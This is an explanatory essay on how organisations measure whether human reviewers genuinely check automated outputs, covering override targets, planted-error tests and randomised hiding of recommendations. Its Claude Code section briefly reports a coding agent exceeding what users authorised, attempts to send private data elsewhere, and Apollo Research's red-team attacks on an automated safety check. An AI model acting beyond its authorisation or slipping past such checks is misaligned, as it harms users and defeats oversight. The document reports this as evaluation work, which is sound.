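The Dutch authority describes a firm that assesses claims for insurers, who save money when they pay fewer claims. The firm tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Suppose its software recommends paying 600 of 1,000 claims, all 600 valid, and the assessors reject 100 of these to please the insurers. They have changed 10% of the results, and an observer who judged independence by overrides would take this as a sign of it, even though the changes denied 100 people money they were owed.

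In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, a study of bail in Kentucky, Albright (2019) found signs of bias in judges' overrides. The state recommended that judges release defendants with low or moderate risk scores without money bail. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with the same scores. Counting overrides would not have shown that the child welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced a racial disparity by departing from an algorithm, while these judges created one.

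### Override targets

A manager who worries about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 5% of outputs. If the system has a 1% error rate, this target forces them to make mistakes. In 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, but the reviewers must reject 500. Even if they find every error, the other 400 rejections must be of correct outputs, so at least four in five overrides are wrong. For any target t above the error rate e,

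share of overrides that are wrong ≥ 1 − e/t

Most reviewers would do worse than this minimum. The table again assumes yes-or-no decisions.

| Reviewer meeting the 5% target | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Catches half of the errors | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Rejects at random | 5 | 495 | 590 |

With no review, there would be 100 wrong results. The perfect reviewer in the first row would leave none without the target, but having to meet it leads that reviewer to leave four times as many wrong results as no review would.

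A lower target could also do harm. Review helps only if more than half of the overrides are justified. With a catch rate of d, justified overrides make up e·d of all outputs, so the change in the share of wrong results is

t − 2·e·d

If a system gets 1% of decisions wrong, requiring reviewers to change more than 2% of its decisions leaves more wrong results than no review would. This is true even if the reviewers catch every error, because they would also have to change more correct decisions than wrong ones. If they catch only half of the errors, the limit falls to 1%.

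A target for overrides does less damage if an override only sends the case to a colleague for another look. Reviewers may also protect the results by meeting the target with trivial changes, such as rewording a letter. The target then does little harm, but the override rate no longer measures disagreement.

If a system has a 10% error rate, reviewers could meet a 5% override target by rejecting only incorrect outputs. A manager would have to know the error rate to choose such a target, and would have to lower the target whenever the system improved. Suppose the developers reduce the error rate from 5% to 1% and the manager leaves the target at 5%. A reviewer who used to meet it by catching every error must now also reject 400 correct outputs in every 10,000.

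## Testing reviewers with outputs known to be wrong

An override target makes reviewers reject more outputs. A manager can test whether they reject the right ones by adding *planted errors*, which are outputs that the test's organisers know to be wrong, to the reviewers' ordinary work. The share of planted errors that a reviewer rejects directly measures the reviewer's catch rate for errors of that kind.

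### How a planted-error test works

Suppose a benefits office wants to know how many of its software's wrong awards its caseworkers catch. The managers choose errors that the software could plausibly make, such as an income with a misplaced decimal point or one that leaves out a second job. They can find examples in past complaints and appeals, then add these errors to copies of closed files.

The managers then add these files to the caseworkers' normal queues at random times, in the same format as the other files. The caseworkers may know that the office runs such tests, but they shouldn't know which files are planted. The software must intercept each planted file after the caseworker decides, so that the office doesn't pay a false award.

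The office records whether the caseworker approved or rejected each planted file, and preferably why. A caseworker who rejects a file because it lacks a signature has not noticed the missing second job. The office also needs to know how often caseworkers reject correct awards, since a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

The catch rate d is the number of planted errors rejected divided by the number planted, n. Its margin of error, at the usual 95% level, is roughly

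margin of error = 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) ÷ n)

If the caseworkers reject 62 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is 62%, give or take 9.5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many planted errors, and hiding that many can require a lot of ordinary cases.

| Planted errors | Margin of error for a 50% catch rate | Total outputs if 1 in 100 is planted |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±20 points | 2,500 |
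| 100 | ±10 points | 10,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 100,000 |

The formula doesn't work for perfect scores. If a caseworker catches all 20 planted errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, but someone who catches 86% of such errors would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The formula also treats each planted error as independent evidence. If five caseworkers handle all 100 files, the office learns much more about those five than about their colleagues.

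The result also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose 50 of the 100 were misplaced decimal points and 50 were missing second jobs, and the caseworkers caught 48 of the decimal errors and 14 of the missing jobs. If nine in ten of the software's real errors are missing jobs, the caseworkers catch only about 35% of real errors, not the 62% they caught in the test. The managers therefore need a rough idea of how common each kind of error is in the software's real output, and errors found by accident can help with that.

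### A dangerous command among permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a planted-error test of the permission prompts that appear before a coding agent acts. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

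Only 143 of the 1,053 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% with a margin of error of about two points. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

To tell whether the testers were rubber-stamping, we would need to know how often they refused harmless prompts, which Anthropic does not report. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, roughly the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts of all kinds, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one. They would then resemble reviewer B in the earlier example, who could detect some errors but missed most. After 50 prompts, however, a 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands would be barely higher than the rate for harmless ones.

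Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early figure of 17% and the late figure of 5% come from different people. The fall could reflect fatigue or habit, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, in which case part of the difference was there from the start. Planting several dangerous commands in each person's session could separate the two explanations, but a tester who noticed one would probably look out for more.

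### Why 97% approval could not reveal this

Anthropic writes that a 97% approval rate "suggests many users are clicking through reflexively". The planted command is much better evidence for this than the approval rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else, approves 99.9% of prompts. That is only 0.1 percentage points lower than the rate for someone who approves everything and so catches none of the dangerous ones.

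Users also refuse harmless commands, perhaps because they have thought of a better approach, which makes it hard to tell from the approval rate whether they catch the few dangerous ones. Suppose users refuse 3% of harmless commands. Their approval rate is then 96.9% if they catch every dangerous command and 97.0% if they catch none.

An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a lower approval rate of 93%. If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started proposing better commands.

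Users had also changed which prompts they saw. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands. These choices probably removed mostly prompts users would have approved, so on their own they should have lowered the approval rate.

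### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, because a plan appears at a natural pause, while permission prompts may interrupt a programmer dozens or hundreds of times a day.

But users would also reject more plans if more plans needed changing. A command to run a test is usually either fine or not, while a plan involves many choices that a programmer might make differently. Rejecting a plan is also a convenient way to ask for a better one. If half of all plans needed revision and only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, users who reviewed both equally carefully would still reject plans far more often.

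The 39% shows that users are willing to refuse Claude Code's proposals. To find out whether they review plans better, a researcher would have to plant a serious flaw in some plans and see how many users noticed.

### How far the 13.6% applies

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if they deleted a file. They may also have assumed, correctly, that a research vendor would not let them do real damage. Both factors could have made them less careful than a programmer whose production database was at risk. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

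They were also not the users behind the 97%, so we can't combine the two figures and conclude that Claude Code's users approve 86% of dangerous commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study while promoting auto mode, an automated check that replaces most permission prompts.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Both caught 137 commands, and neither caught 110. Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch.

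A high catch rate would mean little if auto mode blocked nearly everything. In the earlier post, a previous version of the check was fairly selective, blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking people to click "OK" will not keep them safe. But he pointed out that auto mode would have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The 13.6% describes how these testers reviewed a stream of prompts, and someone who checks one important change with full attention may do much better.

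### Wrong advice in medical trials

Medical researchers have used planted errors to study how doctors respond to bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, the one with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. The radiologists first saw ten mammograms with correct suggestions from the system, which gave them a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

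According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the system suggested the right category and 45.5% when it suggested a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Radiologists may have rejected wrong suggestions more often than these figures indicate, because they could reject one wrong category and choose another. The system was a simulation with a 30% error rate, so radiologists using a real product might behave differently.

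Training in the weaknesses of AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

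Graders scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor belonged to. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three sound cases, it must have averaged about 62% on the three with errors, a drop of 23 points instead of the 12 across all six.

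The trial doesn't give a catch rate either. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors may have avoided a planted error because they never looked at it. Doctors could also earn partial credit, for example by choosing sensible next steps after a wrong diagnosis.

Zwaan and colleagues replied that any wrong information has this effect. A doctor who gets a wrong diagnosis from a trusted colleague may also do worse. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed AI advice with sound AI advice, but not with the same flawed advice from a person, so their result can't show that doctors accepted the flawed advice because the errors came from a machine.

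An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports this objection. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes the experiment as using advice written entirely by people, some of which the researchers labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate regardless of its label. Other research is less consistent, and in one study people judged a machine more harshly than a human expert with the same error rate.

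The objection affects the choice of remedy, since a course on the failings of AI may not help much if doctors defer to any confident source. But a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors would stop a wrong recommendation still needs the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs they notice, because a missed error harms the patient whatever made the doctor miss it.

Planted errors can also show whether a change to the review process helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each assessed six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed recommendations. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin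 of error of about six points. The ratings may help less with real errors if the rating models tend to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the recommendation.

### A system that gets worse

Reviewers are also supposed to notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each recording came with a recommendation from an AI system that the researchers said had been 96% accurate in earlier validation. In fact, they had set the recommendations by hand so that the share of correct ones fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

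Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were right whenever they rejected the recommendation. Their catch rate was therefore 58%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and they accepted the other 42% of the wrong recommendations.

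Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. People can evidently correct some individual errors without noticing that the system as a whole has become less reliable. A hospital that relies on its doctors to report a faulty update might therefore not learn of the fault for a long time.

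Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the recommendation before answering. As the AI got worse, participants in the first group became less confident in their first answers, even though those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants questioned their own judgment instead of the AI's.

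The experiment exaggerates some features of a real failure. A medical system would rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They therefore can't separate the effect of the bad recommendations on the final result from that of the mismatched pictures. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could also have contributed.

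### Fictional weapons in airport baggage

Many airports routinely test security screeners with planted threats. A *threat image projection* system inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener should report it as they would a real weapon. The system records the response and tells the screener how they did. Screeners judge bags rather than the outputs of an automated system, but the problem is the same. Nearly all bags are harmless, so a screener who cleared every bag would almost always be right.

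Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports, following EU rules, set a minimum hit rate, the share of projected weapons that a screener finds. Screeners who fall below the minimum must take extra training and pass a test before screening passengers' bags again.

Hit rates are usually between 80% and 90%, but some of the images are too easy. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from a European airport. The images had an average hit rate of 88%, and the screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object or float at an odd angle. Others were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in trays, 65% looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of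 bags and suitcases.

The hit rate therefore probably overstates the share of real weapons that screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners, which would be a hit rate of 5%. The 5% and the 88% may come from very different tests, but the gap between them is a reason to be cautious about hit rates measured with projected images.

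Projected images are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons they find. Screeners who find more of the projected images also do better in a separate certification test. If all screeners at an airport face similar images, one who finds 70% of them is probably weaker than one who finds 90%, even if both would find a smaller share of real weapons. A benefits office could likewise use planted errors to find out which teams need help before it knows exactly how many real errors they miss.

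### Rare errors

People are more likely to miss something if it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, experimenters have raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% or more just by making the targets rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as many targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Radiologists and security officers show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when they are rare.

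When targets are rare, the main change is that people want more evidence before they report one. In signal detection theory, this is a change in response bias, not sensitivity. It is partly reasonable, because an odd shape in a suitcase is less likely to be a gun if almost no suitcases contain guns. People also stop searching sooner.

A test with too many planted errors can therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their normal work. Suppose caseworkers catch 90% of errors in an exercise where half of the files are wrong. If errors are rare in their daily work and the effect is as large as in the experiments, they might catch only 60–70% there. The medical trials may have this weakness, since the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in the mammogram experiment and half the time in the altered version of the Qazi trial. Anthropic's study largely avoided this problem by showing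 each tester only one dangerous command.

If planted errors are rare, a test needs many outputs to measure how often reviewers catch them. At one planted error per 1,000 outputs, measuring a 50% catch rate to within five points takes 400,000 outputs. An organisation can spread a few planted errors over many reviewers, as Anthropic did, and get a fairly precise figure for the whole group, but it learns almost nothing about any one person.

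Even a few planted errors can change what reviewers are used to seeing. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and the organisation plants an error in every hundredth output, wrong outputs become about 11 times as common. Reviewers may become more alert, which is one purpose of threat image projection, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the planting continues.

Making reviewers more alert in this way can also increase false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them slow down and having them work in pairs. Only one attempt increased detection. It inserted short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting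 known cases into breast screening did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read each scan.

The kind of feedback also matters. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who learned the result of every answer became more reluctant to report rare targets, apparently because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. In an experiment with mammograms, feedback that exaggerated the number of missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. An office that praises its caseworkers for each correct approval could therefore make them less likely to object when an award is wrong.

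### Errors that are too easy or too hard

Tests of auto mode show how much the choice of test errors can affect the result, even when the reviewer is a machine. In the earlier post, Anthropic reported that the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. With only 52 real cases, the 17% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the two sets contained different kinds of action. Still, a company that had tested only the artificial attempts would have overestimated its system.

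Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which wrote artificial attacks to find weaknesses in auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could improve the check, but kept another set secret for the second round of testing. In that round, the check caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed. If Apollo had reused the shared attacks, a good score might have meant only that the check now recognised those particular attacks. Human reviewers can also learn to recognise a fixed set of planted errors, so an organisation needs to keep making new ones.

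Errors can also be too hard to detect, such as failing to count a second job that nothing in the claimant's file mentions. If the software really makes such errors, a test that includes them will correctly show that review does not stop them. But it would be unfair to conclude that the caseworkers are inattentive.

To tell these explanations apart, the office could give the same planted errors to a few experienced colleagues who have plenty of time and know that some of the files are wrong. If the colleagues catch 95% and the caseworkers catch 40%, the caseworkers probably need more time, training or attention. If the colleagues catch only 45%, most of the errors are hard to see from the file, and the office should look for better information.

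### Reviewers who know about the test

The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls its suggested tests with misleading outputs "mystery shopping", after the practice of shops sending in pretend customers to check the service. The organisation can also introduce misleading data, which is a slightly different test. A caseworker can catch an output that a manager has changed by comparing it with the file. But if the manager puts a false payslip in the file, the software's calculation may be correct, and the caseworker has to doubt the payslip itself.

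Reviewers who know when a test is taking place may be more careful than usual. If an office announces that it will plant errors during the first week of March, the catch rate from that week is a poor guide to the rate in April. Random tests throughout the year, like those airport screeners face, are better. Even if everyone knows about them, reviewers have the same reason to be careful with every file.

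Planted errors defeat this purpose if reviewers can tell that they were planted. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might start looking for signs of a projected image instead of weapons. Similarly, a caseworker who notices that every planted file has an unusually recent reference number could look for those numbers instead of errors. She would score 100% on the test and might still approve every real error. Checking the files for such clues before the test is worthwhile, as is asking reviewers afterwards how they knew an output was wrong.

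Tests can also make reviewers too suspicious. If a caseworker's career suffers when she misses a planted error but not when she rejects a correct award, she has a good reason to reject anything doubtful. Her catch rate will rise, and so will the number of claimants who wait longer for money they are owed. The office should therefore report her false override rate alongside her catch rate.

Monitoring can also discourage reviewers from challenging an algorithm, but the Dutch authority thinks organisations can reduce this risk through the way they carry out and explain the monitoring. An office could, for instance, tell its caseworkers in advance that it uses planted errors, publish catch rates for teams instead of individuals, and promptly show people the errors they missed. Caseworkers would then have less reason to fear the test and a better chance of recognising a missing second job next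 time.

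## Comparing decisions made with and without the automated output

Planted errors show what reviewers do with a wrong output. An organisation can find out how much of their everyday agreement comes from seeing the output by hiding it in some cases and comparing those decisions with the ones made when it is shown. If reviewers choose the system's answer just as often without seeing it, their agreement is mostly *independent concurrence*, meaning they would have reached the same answer unaided. If they choose it much less often, the output is influencing them.

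### Hiding the output at random

Suppose two benefits offices each take 2,000 claims and randomly split them in half. For one half, caseworkers see the software's recommendation before they decide. For the other, the software makes a recommendation but doesn't display it, and the office later checks whether the caseworker's decision matched it.

| | Agreement when shown | Agreement when hidden | Difference |
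|---|---|---|---|
| North office | 98% | 96% | 2 points |
| South office | 98% | 70% | 28 points |

An ordinary approval log would show 98% agreement in both offices. In the north office, caseworkers would have agreed with almost all of the recommendations without seeing them. In the south office, seeing the recommendations raised agreement by 28 percentage points. With 1,000 claims in each half, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.5 points in the north office and 3 points in the south office.

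The claims reviewed without the automated recommendation have to be chosen at random. If managers hid the recommendations only for simple claims, reviewers' decisions would usually match them because the claims were simple, and the recommendations would seem to influence reviewers less than they do.

### Two possible decisions in every case

Statisticians describe this comparison in terms of *potential outcomes*, which are the results that would follow under each condition, although only one of them ever happens. Let R be the recommendation, D(1) the decision the caseworker would make after seeing it, and D(0) the decision the same caseworker would make on the same claim without seeing it. Every claim then belongs to one of four groups:

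| | Agrees when shown: D(1) = R | Disagrees when shown: D(1) ≠ R |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when hidden: D(0) = R | Independent concurrence | Pushed away |
| Disagrees when hidden: D(0) ≠ R | Drawn to the output | Independent disagreement |

Nobody can observe both decisions for one claim under ordinary conditions, so the office can't say which group a particular claim belongs to. But the random split makes the two halves alike on average, which gives

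agreement when shown − agreement when hidden = share drawn − share pushed away

Seeing the recommendation might push a caseworker who distrusts the software away from an answer she would otherwise have chosen. The difference is therefore a net figure, and a small one could result from large movements in both directions that mostly cancel out. Very high agreement rules out such large movements. In the north office, caseworkers disagree with only 4% of hidden recommendations, so seeing the recommendation can't have drawn them to it in more than 4% of claims. The true share is between 2% and 4% in the north office and between 28% and 30% in the south office.

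A two-point difference can still matter. North office caseworkers' decisions differ from the software's recommendations in 4% of cases when they can't see the recommendation and 2% when they can, so showing it halves the disagreement. If the software is wrong in 4% of cases and the unaided caseworkers disagree only with its errors, the share of errors they catch falls from 100% to at most 50% when they see the recommendation.

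The comparison also doesn't show how carefully caseworkers read the claims. Those in the North office might study a claim when they have no recommendation and barely read it when they have one. Their decisions would hardly change, because the software usually recommends what they would have decided.

### When influence is useful

Good advice should change people's minds, so the south office's 28 points are not necessarily a sign of rubber-stamping. Whether the software's influence improves decisions depends on how often the software is right.

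Suppose an automated system makes yes-or-no decisions on claims and is right on 98% of them. Caseworkers who agree with it on 70% of claims when unaided must be right on only 68–72%. Once they see its recommendations and accept 98% of them, they are right on at least 96% of claims, so the system's influence has prevented many mistakes.

Suppose the software is right on 75% of claims. Unaided caseworkers could be right on as many as 95%, if their objections include all of the wrong recommendations. When they see the recommendations and accept 98%, their accuracy must be between 73% and 77%. Seeing the recommendations could therefore have lowered the office's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

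Both cases have the same agreement rates, 98% and 70%. To tell them apart, the office also has to find out whether caseworkers move towards correct recommendations more than towards incorrect ones.

### The Dane County bail trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, withheld risk scores from judicial officers in randomly chosen cases. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a *signature bond*, a signed promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The scores come from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation.

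*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. Prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group because only the clerk knew the next number. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

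The later analysis by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, covers 1,891 people's first arrests during the early part of the trial. Its counts give these results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Agreed when it was a signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) |
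| Agreed when it was cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Judge required cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points. This net effect is modest, but the recommendation could have drawn the judge to it in anywhere from 5.6% to 30.1% of cases. That range is much wider than in the benefits offices because the judge disagreed with the recommendation so often.

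The last row of the table shows why it matters to compare agreement as well as decisions. The judge required cash bail about equally often in both groups, and Imai and colleagues had found little overall effect on the judge's decisions in the early data. But the judge followed recommendations of both kinds more often after seeing them, and the extra cash bail in some cases almost offset the extra signature bonds in others.

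### Did the score improve the judge's decisions?

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a signature bond as correct if the person would stay out of trouble on one, and cash bail as correct otherwise. They could not observe what people who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond, but the random split let them work around this.

Suppose 75 of every 100 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If 60 of them received one when the score was hidden, the other 15 had to post bail unnecessarily. If 63 received one when the score was shown, 12 had to post bail unnecessarily. Because the total is the same in both groups, three more correct signature bonds mean three fewer cases of unnecessary bail, and the researchers don't need to know that the total is 75.

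With this method, they found no significant improvement in accuracy when the judge saw the recommendation. They also found no significant evidence, for recommendations of either bail or signature bonds, that seeing the score helped the judge override it correctly. In these early data, the judge followed the recommendations more often after seeing them but apparently did not make better decisions.

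The method assumes that the score affects an arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that one case doesn't influence the next. The researchers used only first arrests to make the second assumption more plausible. It could still fail if a judge who has read hundreds of printouts learns to guess what a hidden one contains. Agreement would then rise in the cases where the score was hidden, and the comparison would understate the score's influence.

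*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the trial's final report, supports the same general picture. The clearest example is people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime. They received signature bonds in 45% of cases when the score was available and 58% when it was not. Yet 28% of the group with scores committed a new crime before their cases ended, compared with 27% of the group without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

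Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. First, the score may not have distinguished high-risk from low-risk people very well in Dane County, in which case following it more closely would not have helped. Second, bail may have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a low cash bail. If so, even an excellent score could have done little to reduce crime through bail decisions.

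According to the report, the prosecuting and defence lawyers could see the score when the judge could, so some of the score's influence may have come through the lawyers' arguments. The trial measured the effect of making the score available in the courtroom, which is what the county needed to know, but not the effect on a judge who reads the score alone.

### Suggested labels and a much larger effect

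The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* were influenced much more than the judge. They read 200 excerpts from community conversations about Covid-19 in New York and chose which themes applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

When annotators worked without suggestions, the overlap between their majority labels and those of the language model GPT-4 was 40%. When they saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. It stayed in this range even when annotators were told that the suggestions came from an AI.

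Seeing the suggestions accounted for 41 to 47 points of the overlap. An individual annotator's behaviour may have changed less, because majority voting magnifies a shift. If each annotator's chance of choosing a suggested label rose from 45% to 70%, and they decided independently, the chance that at least three of five chose it would rise from about 41% to 84%. But even under the strictest rule, which required all five to agree, the overlap rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

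Procedural checks would not have revealed this influence. Annotators who saw suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for those who did not, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed test questions about as often as the other annotators and felt more confident that they understood the task.

The material was deliberately ambiguous, so we can't say how many of the changed labels were improvements. But the changes affected what people in the conversations appeared to care about. The majority found someone basing a vaccine decision on data in only four excerpts without suggestions, compared with 19 with them.

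The influence also distorted the measurement of the model's accuracy. On F1, a standard accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels, and the same answers averaged 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company could overestimate an AI system's accuracy in the same way if it measures how often the system matches reviewers who have already seen its outputs, as in the Utah prescription pilot.

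### Asking for a decision first

In a *judge-first* design, the reviewer records a decision, sees the automated output, and then makes a final decision. Researchers can compare the two decisions in each case to see which outputs changed the reviewer's mind.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use this design to define two measures:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right

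relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, as does Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes these cases.

Suppose two caseworkers, Maria and Tom, each decide the same 1,000 yes-or-no claims, and their first decisions happen to be identical.

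| First decision | Software | Claims | Maria's final decision matches software | Tom's final decision matches software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 890 | 890 | 890 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 980 | 980 |

Maria and Tom both agree with the software on 90% of claims before seeing its recommendation and 98% afterwards. The hidden-output comparison would therefore give the same result for both. But the two measures differ:

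| | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Right final decisions | 982 | 958 |

Tom switches to the software's answer in 80% of disputes, whether the software is right or wrong. The two measures add up to 100% for anyone who switches equally often in both cases. Maria's add up to 175% because she switches far more often when the software is right.

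Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the final decisions are better than those either the person or the AI would have made alone. Maria meets this standard, since the software alone would have been right on 970 claims and she alone on 910. Tom does not, although the software has improved his decisions.

Relative self-reliance measures how often a reviewer keeps a right answer when the software gives a wrong one. The catch rate also depends on how often the reviewer had the right answer to start with. The software made 30 errors, and Maria and Tom had already made ten of the same errors themselves. Maria rejected 16 of the 30, so her catch rate is 53%, but her relative self-reliance is 80% because she had the right answer in only the other 20 cases.

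A high score on both measures isn't always achievable, either. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could recognise, the person should always follow either the AI or their own judgement, whichever is more accurate on average. If Tom can't tell when the software is wrong, he should accept all of its recommendations. His relative self-reliance would then be zero, but he would be right on 970 claims instead of 958. Guo and colleagues argue more generally that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical basis and can lead to contradictions.

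### What people do when they disagree with the AI

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who each judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. Some participants also saw which words had most influenced its answer.

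| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |

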